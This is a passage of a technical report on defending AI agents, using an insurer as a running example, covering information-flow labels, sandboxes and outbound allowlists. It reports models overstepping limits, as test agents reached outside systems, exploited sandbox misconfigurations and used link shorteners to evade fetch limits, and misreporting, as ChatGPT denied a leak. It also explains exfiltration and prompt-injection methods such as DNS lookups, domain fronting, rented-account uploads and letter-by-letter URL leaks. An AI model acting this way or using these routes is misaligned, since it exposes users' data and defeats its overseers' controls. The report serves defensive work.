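Labels account for only part of the security scores. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and labels matter in 47 of them. In the other 97, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it.

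### Data kept between requests

CaMeL and FIDES were designed around single tasks, but an agent may save data for later ones. Suppose the insurer's agent reads an attacker's e-mail on Monday and saves the false bank account it gives for a building company. On Tuesday, the agent receives a legitimate request to pay that company. Even if the plan for that request is correct, the money would go to the attacker.

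SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, stores each result in three parts: the value, its labels and a short description. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions. It writes one complete plan, and software checks every flow in that plan before any tool runs. Saved values keep their original labels when a plan uses them. The false account number would still be labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so the software would block any payment that used it.

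Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. They also split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so that later steps depended on saved results.

| Test | Labels | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

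Hiding the saved values did little harm to the agent's memory. With labels on, later plans retrieved the right saved result 89.9 percent of the time when one was available. The integrity rule was far more disruptive because it rejected plans that passed outside data to sensitive tools.

In the single-request test, turning on SPA's labels stopped four successful attacks out of 949 and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The attacks were weak, however. Even when Girrens and Wang let later planning models read the saved values, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded, and they acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests attacks that wait in memory. The results therefore give much stronger evidence that the labels reduce task completion than that they prevent attacks.

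### Recovering after a refusal

Under the mixing rule, labels only get stricter, so an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to use its important tools for the rest of the task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that offers the agent permitted ways to continue.

One way is to read the page in a temporary branch. The software copies the agent's conversation and its current labels into the branch, where the agent opens the page. The branch may return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number within limits or a choice from a list. The software discards the rest of the branch, so the main conversation never contains the page. The insurer's price agent, which returns only a price per square metre, works on the same principle.

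Another way is a single-use approval. A person, a rule or a second model examines the exact call and approves it without changing any labels, so the approval can't be reused for another recipient or amount.

Before a call runs, APPA also checks the label that the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it in one step. Checking only the agent's existing labels would not stop the e-mail, because they would not reflect the confidential data until after the call.

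Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with other set-ups in 6,600 test episodes, using three current models. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA protected. Agents using APPA completed 64.2 to 76.7 percent of tasks on a public benchmark of threats to agents, and 87 to 91 percent on the developers' own set of office workflows. With one of the models, removing the suggested ways to continue cut completion of the office workflows to 35.0 percent, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5 percent. Much of the completed work therefore depended on these recovery features, although no attack succeeded when either was removed.

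These completion rates can't be compared directly with those from AgentDojo, which Kravchenko and colleagues left out because current models resist its attacks without any defence. The 1,320 episodes repeat 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different designs would be.

The comparison with FIDES is weaker still. In the office workflows, attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 percent of episodes with FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows tested, such as one on the exact recipient. On the public benchmark with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, one FIDES set-up completed more tasks than APPA.

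A branch, like the insurer's claim form, limits the format of an answer but can't ensure that it is true. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo anything its tools have already done, such as sending a message.

### Consent from the data's owner

The systems described so far mostly guard against hidden instructions, but a person can also talk an agent into disclosing data in ordinary conversation, for example by presenting the request as shared work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels each sensitive record with its owner and the people the owner has authorised. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share data. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model that does not see the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records and blocks anything derived from them. The agent must then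 ask the owner for consent.

In one type of attack, agents that relied on detailed privacy instructions leaked 52.2 percent of the sensitive items, while agents with FlowSeal leaked 0.5 percent. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 percent completed with the best alternative. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 34.7 percent to zero.

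But the harmless tasks did not require sharing sensitive data. When Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests for such data and told the owners to consent if asked, agents with FlowSeal shared only 32.7 percent of the records, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent for the alternatives. These agents also asked for consent less often. At the insurer, a policyholder's daughter might never receive the decision, even though the policyholder would have agreed to share it.

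FlowSeal's guarantee also depends on the model that compares the texts. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that let everything through, leakage rose to 24.9 percent. When they used a rule that blocked everything sent to unknown recipients, the agent completed no tasks. They did not test prompt injection, so the insurer would need a separate defence against it.

### Who assigns the labels

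All these systems depend on someone supplying correct labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear test of whether the software enforces its labels, but a deployer doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. If the insurer marked a customer's free-text notes as trusted because they sit in its own database, an instruction hidden in an old claim would pass every check.

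A deployer can take many labels from existing records. FlowSeal uses e-mail senders, document permissions and contact lists to identify owners. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's domain, which makes the address more reliable than the message's contents. This check doesn't show whether someone has broken into the sender's account.

Tools without labels also cause problems, especially when another company supplies them. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive action depends on one of them. It then refuses the call unless an approved procedure assigns a label. A deployer can therefore label its most sensitive tools first and the others later.

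### Free text and label creep

Labels work best on separate fields. When a model writes a paragraph from an e-mail, a web page and a customer record, there is no reliable way to tell which source influenced each sentence, so the safe course is to apply the restrictions of all three to the whole paragraph. Over a long task, more and more data ends up with strict labels it may not need, a problem known as label creep.

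Splitting the work among agents helps limit label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls in systems of 5 to 20 agents. Fewer calls ended up with a sensitive label when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly, and when a few of them handled all the sensitive tools. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor. Even the best arrangement left some label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that deployers also need a safe way to relax labels. Their simulation used no language model and measured how labels spread, not how many tasks failed.

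*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs actually contributed to each tool call. On AgentDojo, with a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a necessary one in 3.9 percent of episodes. At that rate, about 1,950 of the insurer's 50,000 claims a year would have a missing label. A missing label would cause a leak only if the agent then sent the data to the wrong person, but the insurer would no longer have a guarantee against leaks.

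### Leaks that labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of action. Suppose it searches for repair prices only when a customer's policy covers the damage. Even if the query contains no customer data, the search company could learn whether the customer is covered from the presence or absence of a search.

FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read something secret. SPA applies a decision's labels to every action that depends on it, which contributes to its many refusals. CaMeL attempts the same, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. In one, a secret could affect an unlabelled value through a step the program skipped. In another, software outside the label tracking retried blocked plans, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret piece by piece.

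Garby and colleagues built their own system with a computer-checked proof that rules out the first kind of gap. Its planning model can endorse untrusted data, but only through an explicit step that a reviewer can find. It completed roughly twice as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels could have stopped these attacks only by forbidding every payment based on the file, because telling a false bill from a genuine one requires judging its content.

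### Using labels at the insurer

The insurer can add labels to its routine claims process with little extra work, because code already checks the fixed fields that the three agents exchange. It would label the fields in its database, treat everything from e-mails and web pages as untrusted, and permit endorsement at only a few points, such as the check on the price range. AgentDojo's high refusal rates come from many different tasks, but the insurer has only one process, so it can find most wrongful refusals by testing with fictitious claims.

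Unusual claims are harder, because the agent handling them mixes an e-mail, web pages and a customer record in one context. A full label system would mark almost every draft as untrusted, so the clerk would learn nothing new from the label. The list of permitted readers is more useful. If the agent has opened a second customer's record, the software can stop the draft and show the clerk which two records to compare it with.

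## Isolating the code an agent runs

Labels and policy checks apply when an agent calls a tool. But once the insurer's agent calls a tool to run a script, the script can open files, start programs and connect to the internet without another tool call. The insurer therefore needs a sandbox to limit what the script can reach.

### What enforces the boundary

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either carries it out or rejects it. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives these requests.

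Operating-system limits rely on the computer's kernel, which blocks whatever the sandbox's rules forbid. Seatbelt works this way on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the limits also apply to any program that the sandboxed one starts. This kind of sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent work with the user's real files and tools. But the sandboxed program makes requests directly to the kernel that runs the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape the sandbox.

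An ordinary container has the same weakness, because it shares the host computer's kernel. gVisor, an open-source system from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. The second kernel handles most requests itself and relies on the host for much less, so an attacker usually has to break through both kernels. The extra layer slows down programs that make many requests, and some software doesn't work with it.

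A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, separates it from the host. A program that takes over the VM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. However, a VM takes longer to start because it has to boot a whole operating system, and it uses more memory.

However strong an isolation boundary is, it protects only what the code inside it can't access. A VM with access to the user's entire disk protects the user's files less well than a simple operating-system sandbox that can read only one folder.

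### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic explained why three of its products use different sandboxes.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer | A VM on the user's computer |
| What enforces the boundary | gVisor | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor |
| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Most of the computer for reading, the project folder for writing | A folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder |
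| User's local credentials | Out of reach | Readable unless the deployer blocks them | Kept outside the VM |

The chat service claude.ai never runs code on the user's machine, so its sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' data apart.

Claude Code needs more access because developers want it to change their actual projects. It originally asked before every write, command and network connection, and users soon stopped paying close attention. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that lets commands run without asking as long as they stay within its limits, which cut permission prompts by 84 percent. That figure doesn't show how many leaks the sandbox prevented, but fewer prompts should make it easier for users to consider each one.

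Anthropic's Cowork is for office workers, whom the company doesn't expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine (VM), and no program outside the VM could grant an exception. Claude Code has a program outside its sandbox that can grant exceptions, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox.

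Under this strict design, Cowork stopped working entirely if the VM failed to start, so it couldn't help the user fix the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, which communicates with the model and chooses actions, out of the VM and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still restricts the code the agent runs. However, the VM no longer contains the effects of a flaw in the agent program itself.

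Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM because they were hard to audit there, they could break when the VM was updated, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. Outside the VM, a malicious local server can do whatever the user's account permits, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

### Why file and network limits need each other

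Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that neither file limits nor network limits are effective alone. If a program can read private files and connect anywhere, it can send the files out. If its network access is blocked but it can write anywhere, it can alter a start-up file or a commonly used program, which may later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

Either limit could have stopped the theft in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. Claude Code followed a prompt from an employee who had been deceived, and it sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

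Switching on Claude Code's sandbox might not have been enough. In May 2026, its default settings let commands read almost the entire computer, so a deployer had to block access to the credentials folder explicitly. The sandbox blocked connections to new addresses unless the user allowed them, and an employee who believed the request came from a colleague might have done so. Administrators can use a setting that blocks unapproved addresses without asking the user.

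After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Even if a script has no network access, its output still reaches the inference provider in the agent's next prompt, and the agent may then use it in an e-mail or a search. The insurer therefore has to limit what its scripts can read, even if it blocks all their connections.

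### Code that runs outside the sandbox

A sandbox for an agent's commands can't contain code that runs before the agent starts work. This happened with the three Claude Code flaws that bypassed the user's consent. A developer who downloaded a project just to review a proposed change could trigger one of them by opening Claude Code in the project's folder. Since fixing the flaws, Anthropic has advised other developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as they would be about a request from the internet.

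Claude Code's documentation from May 2026 describes several other ways in which code or file access could escape the sandbox:

- If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. Administrators could make it refuse instead.
- If a command failed because of the sandbox, Claude could ask the user for permission to run it outside. Administrators could turn this option off.
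- The sandbox covered shell commands and the programs they started, but not Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files. These needed their own permission rules.
- Giving a sandboxed program access to the control channel of Docker, a popular container system, in effect gave it access to the whole computer.

MCP servers also run outside this sandbox by default. Anthropic has published the sandbox software separately, and a deployer can use it to start a local MCP server under similar limits.

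### OpenAI's sandbox for Codex

OpenAI's Codex uses much the same approach as Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, it relies on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its usual mode for local work lets commands change files only in the project folder. A read-only mode is stricter, and a full-access mode removes the limits on file and network access.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains why the company built its own sandbox. Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable VM, offered much stronger isolation but would have cut Codex off from the developer's actual files and tools. It also isn't available on Windows Home editions.

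OpenAI's first prototype limited file changes well but controlled network access poorly. It changed settings so that common programs would send their traffic to a dead address. A malicious program, or one that handled its own connections, could ignore these settings and still connect.

In the current version, commands run under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all of that account's outgoing traffic. Installing this requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid. A deployer can judge other products by asking whether the operating system blocks a forbidden connection or the program is only told not to make it.

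The prototype also made some project folders read-only, including those that hold the settings for Git and Codex. Git's folder can contain scripts that run automatically when a developer uses Git, so an agent that could write there might plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use operating-system limits for developers, who need an agent to work with their own tools. Anthropic uses a VM for people who can't be expected to supervise shell commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated computers such as VMs, with a separate environment for each user or task whose data must stay apart. That advice fits the insurer better than the operating-system limits designed for developers' laptops do.

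### What security staff can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs, files and connections on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't show what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the monitoring software out, so the software could detect only a single opaque process.

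Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs also record only what Cowork was built to report, whereas endpoint software can detect unexpected programs.

Operating-system limits avoid much of this problem because the agent's commands remain ordinary processes on the host. At OpenAI, endpoint software alerts the security team when Codex does something unusual, and the team then uses Codex's logs to find the user's request, the tool calls and the approvals that led to it (OpenAI, 2026). A company that chooses a VM has to replace the endpoint alerts, for example by installing monitoring software inside the VM.

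### Isolation in the developers' own tests

During evaluations in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems from environments their operators had meant to isolate (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary, but it did find models exploiting configuration mistakes. None of these cases compromised an outside system. The search relied on automated monitors, which may have missed cases, but the findings suggest that deployers should check a sandbox's settings at least as carefully as they choose its type.

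Anthropic now recommends that outside organisations testing its models' hacking abilities use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no connection except to the model. The key for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. It also advises testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic did so after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds that Claude used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic described the effects as minimal. A sandbox that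 left the agent free to use the web could not have prevented such actions, even if the agent never broke out of it.

### A sandbox for the insurer's scripts

For routine claims, the insurer doesn't need scripts written by a model. Its own code can multiply the floor area by the price and subtract the customer's deductible. The two-phase agent for unusual claims may need such scripts because its calculations vary. For example, it may have to divide the cost of a repair between two rooms with different floors.

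The insurer should create a new VM for each claim, run these scripts in it, and then delete it. At about 20 unusual claims per working day, a VM that takes ten seconds to start adds little more than three minutes a day, so speed doesn't justify a weaker boundary. If the insurer's server is itself a rented VM that can't run other VMs inside it, a gVisor container is the best alternative.

| Part of the set-up | The insurer's choice |
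|---|---|
| Input | A read-only folder with the figures for one claim |
| Output | One amount, which code outside the VM checks |
| Network | None |
| Credentials | None; the broker stays outside |
| Python library | A reviewed version, already installed |
| Agent loop and other tools | Outside the VM |
| If the VM can't start | The claim goes to a clerk |

The insurer also has to remove the agent's general command shell, or the agent could run the same script directly on the server. The insurer should use an existing hypervisor instead of writing its own isolation software. In Anthropic's experience, established components held up, while a proxy the company built itself failed.

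Willison complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The insurer can test its set-up with a harmless script that tries to read a planted file outside the input folder, write to the server's disk, look up a hostname and open a connection. All four attempts should fail. The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes the VM or its settings.

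The insurer's software can make up for the lost visibility by saving each script, its input and its result outside the VM, where the script can't alter them. If a payment later looks wrong, a clerk can rerun the calculation. The sandbox won't detect a script that calculates the wrong amount, so the clerk still has to check the figure before sending the reply.

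## Limiting the addresses an agent can reach

The insurer can cut its scripts off from the network, but its agents still have to reach the model, the mail service, the customer database and websites with repair prices. The insurer can send all the agents' traffic through an outbound proxy, a program that refuses connections to any address not on an allowlist. This limits leaks whatever their cause, as long as the proxy receives every connection and applies the list correctly. However, the proxy can't stop an agent from misusing an address on the list.

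### The path of a request

Claude Code's sandbox is a well-documented example. Anthropic explains what happens when a shell command inside it tries to reach a website:

1. The operating system blocks direct connections. The command can reach only the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
2. The command tells the proxy which hostname and port it wants. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all.
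3. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to a local address, such as the user's own machine or the internal address where a cloud server obtains its settings.
5. The proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted data.

The proxy checks a name before looking it up, so a refused request can't leak data through the lookup. The check for local addresses was added recently, in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name led to.

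| Control | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Block on direct connections | The program and the numerical address it tries to reach | The reason for the connection |
| Allowlist check | The requested hostname and port | The full web address, the content, the account in use |
| Name lookup | The hostname and its numerical address | Who operates the machine at that address |
| Relay of encrypted data | The amount and timing of the data | The full web address, the content, the account in use |
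| Proxy that decrypts traffic | The full web address, the content and any keys | Data that the sender encrypted separately |

The program making the connection supplies the hostname, and it may supply a false one. It can name an approved site to the proxy, then request another site hosted by the same company inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that this technique, called domain fronting, could get data past Claude Code's allowlist. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect the mismatch. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting, but it is for inserting credentials and does not filter content. A deployer that wants filtering has to run its own proxy, and Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to the traffic that proxy handles.

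Claude Code normally asks the user before connecting to a host that isn't on the list. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows unlisted hosts unless the deployer has turned on a strict setting, so an unattended agent needs that setting. The list also doesn't apply to Claude's page-fetching tool or to local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox. To apply one list to all of the agent's traffic, the deployer has to run the whole agent in a container or VM that can reach the network only through the proxy.

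### Four failures

Researchers have published four cases in which data could get past such limits. In each one the restriction appeared to be working.

| Failure | Period | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code treated an empty allowlist as "allow all" | 20 October to 26 November 2025 | Claude Code now restricts the network even if the list is empty |
| Claude Code's filter and the operating system read a hostname differently | 20 October 2025 to 31 March 2026 | Anthropic corrected the sandbox software |
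| ChatGPT's code environment allowed name lookups | Start not published; ended 20 February 2026 | OpenAI closed the channel |
| Claude Cowork could upload files to any Anthropic account | Known by October 2025; still open in mid-January 2026 | A proxy now checks whose account a request uses |

### An empty list and a misread hostname

A deployer who writes an empty allowlist presumably wants to block all connections, and it should have done so according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code instead allowed all connections (Guan, 2025, *allowedDomains*). It turned on its network restriction only if the list had at least one entry, so a list with one harmless domain was far stricter than an empty one.

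A GitHub user, bendrucker, reported the problem on 18 November 2025, and the security researcher Aonan Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed the underlying library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-66479, covers only the library. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which rates the severity as low. Guan considers that too low for people who relied on the documented behaviour.

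The second flaw affected lists with a wildcard, an entry that approves every hostname ending in a given domain. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how an attacker could exploit it by putting a special character in the middle of a hostname. The filter checked the whole name and approved it because of its ending, but the operating system stopped reading at the special character and connected to the attacker's server.

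Anyone who could get Claude Code to run a command, for instance through a prompt injection, could use this flaw to send out whatever the sandbox could read. A proxy can avoid this kind of mistake by rejecting names with characters that aren't valid in a hostname. Listing only exact names, without wildcards, would also have avoided it.

### The complaint about missing advisories

Guan mainly objects that Anthropic did not warn Claude Code's users about either flaw. The release notes for the first repair mentioned only a correction to how the proxy looked up names. The second flaw had no CVE number and did not appear in the release notes. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users of a broken sandbox believe they are protected.

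Anthropic declined to request a separate CVE for Claude Code in the first case because the cause was in the library. In the second, it replied that it had found the flaw itself. It had published the fix on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Guan doesn't dispute these dates. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that anyone could view the fix.

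Anthropic's reply settles who found the second flaw first, but not whether users needed a warning. Few deployers read a library's code changes, and without a warning, one that had processed customer data during those five months had no reason to search its logs. Guan notes that when the web library React had a serious flaw in 2025, both React and Next.js, which is built on it, published advisories. Anthropic does publish some advisories for Claude Code, including one from February about another sandbox flaw, recorded in GCVE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026).

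A deployer therefore has to test the limit from inside the agent's environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's models reached outside systems from its test environments, the configuration had left internet access on, although Claude's prompt stated that there was none. The first incidents happened in April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had noticed anything. Attempting one connection from inside would have revealed this mistake and the empty-list flaw, but not the misread hostname, which only a specially constructed name would have triggered.

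### Name lookups left open

OpenAI blocked ordinary connections from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, but programs there could still look up hostnames. Name servers pass each lookup along to a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data hidden in the hostnames.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this with a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. When the user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, it sent the patient's name and its assessment to the researchers' server without warning the user or asking for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. Check Point explains that the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't identify the lookups as a transfer. The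 researchers could also send commands back in the replies to the lookups, which gave them control of the environment.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the problem internally. Other deployers can fix it by letting only the proxy look up domain names, and only if the names are on the allowlist. Blocking web traffic alone doesn't stop data from leaving through these lookups.

### An attacker's account at an approved domain

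Claude Cowork ran code in a VM that could reach only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's interface because the product can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that entry.

In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents and a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions. The instructions include a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Without asking for approval, Cowork uses the key to upload to that account a loan document containing partial social security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a second test.

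The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in Claude's code environment before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it when Cowork launched. It advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files. The company then began updating Cowork's VM, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

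After this case, Anthropic came to regard each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain permits everything that anyone can do there, including storing files in a stranger's account. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface. This proxy reads the requests and passes only those that carry the token Anthropic issued to that VM for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is correct. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch an outside address on the agent's behalf.

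Anthropic put this check in the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An upload with the attacker's key looks to the server like an ordinary upload by the attacker. Anthropic itself wrote the allowlist proxy that failed here.

Other products have had similar entries on their lists. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a November 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The default list for its browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain that is too broad, since anyone can open an account there. Deployers should therefore check whether a stranger could receive data through a domain before adding it.

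### Loading only addresses that are already public

Even a simple page request can leak data through the web address, which the site's owner sees in full. OpenAI considered limiting ChatGPT to well-known domains, but *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two objections. A trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one. People also use far more of the web than any list covers, so a strict list would trigger enough warnings that users would learn to click through them.

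The first objection applies only to a check that covers just the first address. A proxy that also checks each redirect can block the untrusted site. The second objection is stronger for a general assistant such as ChatGPT than for the insurer's agent, which needs the same few sites every day.

OpenAI instead checks where a web address came from. Its crawler builds an index of public addresses without access to any user's conversations. If the exact address an agent tries to load is in the index, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that existed beforehand is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request after a warning. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, adds that ChatGPT also accepts addresses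 the user has typed.

An earlier version of the protection, which OpenAI added after the ShadowLeak attack, restricted how ChatGPT could change an address. CCStartup's *chatgpt falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026) describes how a follow-up attack, ZombieAgent, got around this by leaking data one letter at a time, because the agent could still add a single letter to an address. OpenAI then applied the index check to links from e-mails.

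The index makes such attacks harder, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that some data can still leak. If an attacker's site has many pages in the index, the agent's choice of page can convey data. With *N* pages, each request can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. The ten digits of a Dutch bank account number hold 33.2 bits, so an agent could leak them in seven requests with 36 pages, or in three with 4,096. Rehberger suggests temporarily storing pages, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would make the attack harder but not impossible. Rehberger also warns that OpenAI's developers have to remember to apply the check in every product, which they haven't always done.

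OpenAI states that the check protects only against leaks through the address. The check doesn't ensure that a page's content is trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the agent.

### The gap in Claude's page-fetching tool

Anthropic's page-fetching tool also restricts where an address may come from, but without a public index. It accepted addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that appeared on pages the tool had already fetched. Ayush Paul's attack in July 2026 exploited links on fetched pages. Willison (2026) explains that the attacker's site displayed a fake visitor check with a link for each letter of the user's name. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would have seen nothing unusual.

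Claude opened only addresses it had found on a page, as the tool's rule required. The rule didn't stop the attack because the attacker had written the page. Anthropic said it had already found the gap internally and paid Paul no reward.

Even with that gap closed, e-mail can reintroduce the same weakness. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, it accepted any address in a user message. Willison pointed out then that many programs paste outside text into those messages. If the insurer's software put a claim e-mail into a user message, every link in the e-mail would count as one the user had supplied. Developers can also give the tool a list of allowed domains, which would block these links.

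### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched in February for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal and small-business accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting changes.

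| Feature | Effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in ordinary replies |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access |
| File downloads for analysis | Off; users can still upload files |

The index reduces what an attacker can learn from which pages ChatGPT reads, but stored copies prevent this leak. When ChatGPT reads a page from OpenAI's own store, the site's owner receives no request.

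The mode doesn't keep injected instructions out of ChatGPT. Instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent data leaks, especially through connected apps. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it leaves control of apps to the administrator. OpenAI advises against enabling untrusted apps or any action whose result an attacker might be able to see.

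Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, so a company that turns it on for its staff has not restricted the Codex agents its programmers use. Codex has its own network access setting, where a developer can list allowed domains and limit the kinds of web requests.

### The insurer's allowlist

For routine claims, the insurer can remove most of the freedom that these attacks exploit. Its agents handle perhaps 40 flooring and wall materials. If a staff member chooses three price pages for each material, ordinary code can open the right pages once the material is identified. The model then never writes a web address, and routine claims no longer need a search company.

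The list could look like this:

```
DEFAULT: refuse the connection and log it

Reader agent    -> model endpoint, broker
Price agent     -> model endpoint, price pages
Claims agent    -> model endpoint, broker
Broker          -> mail service, customer database
Script VM       -> nothing

Model endpoint:  one exact Amazon hostname in the EU, port 443;
                 only with the insurer's own credential
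Price pages:     120 exact web addresses; read requests only;
                 no redirects to other addresses
Name lookups:    only by the proxy, after the name has passed
```

The entry for the model needs the most care, because Amazon's service accepts requests from all its customers. As in the Cowork case, an injected instruction could supply a key to the attacker's account, and the attacker might then find the prompt in that account's logs. The proxy should therefore remove any credential from the request and add the insurer's. Each request to Amazon carries a signature calculated from its content, so the proxy has to decrypt the request and sign it again. A wildcard for all of Amazon's cloud addresses would be a serious mistake, since they include storage that anyone can rent.

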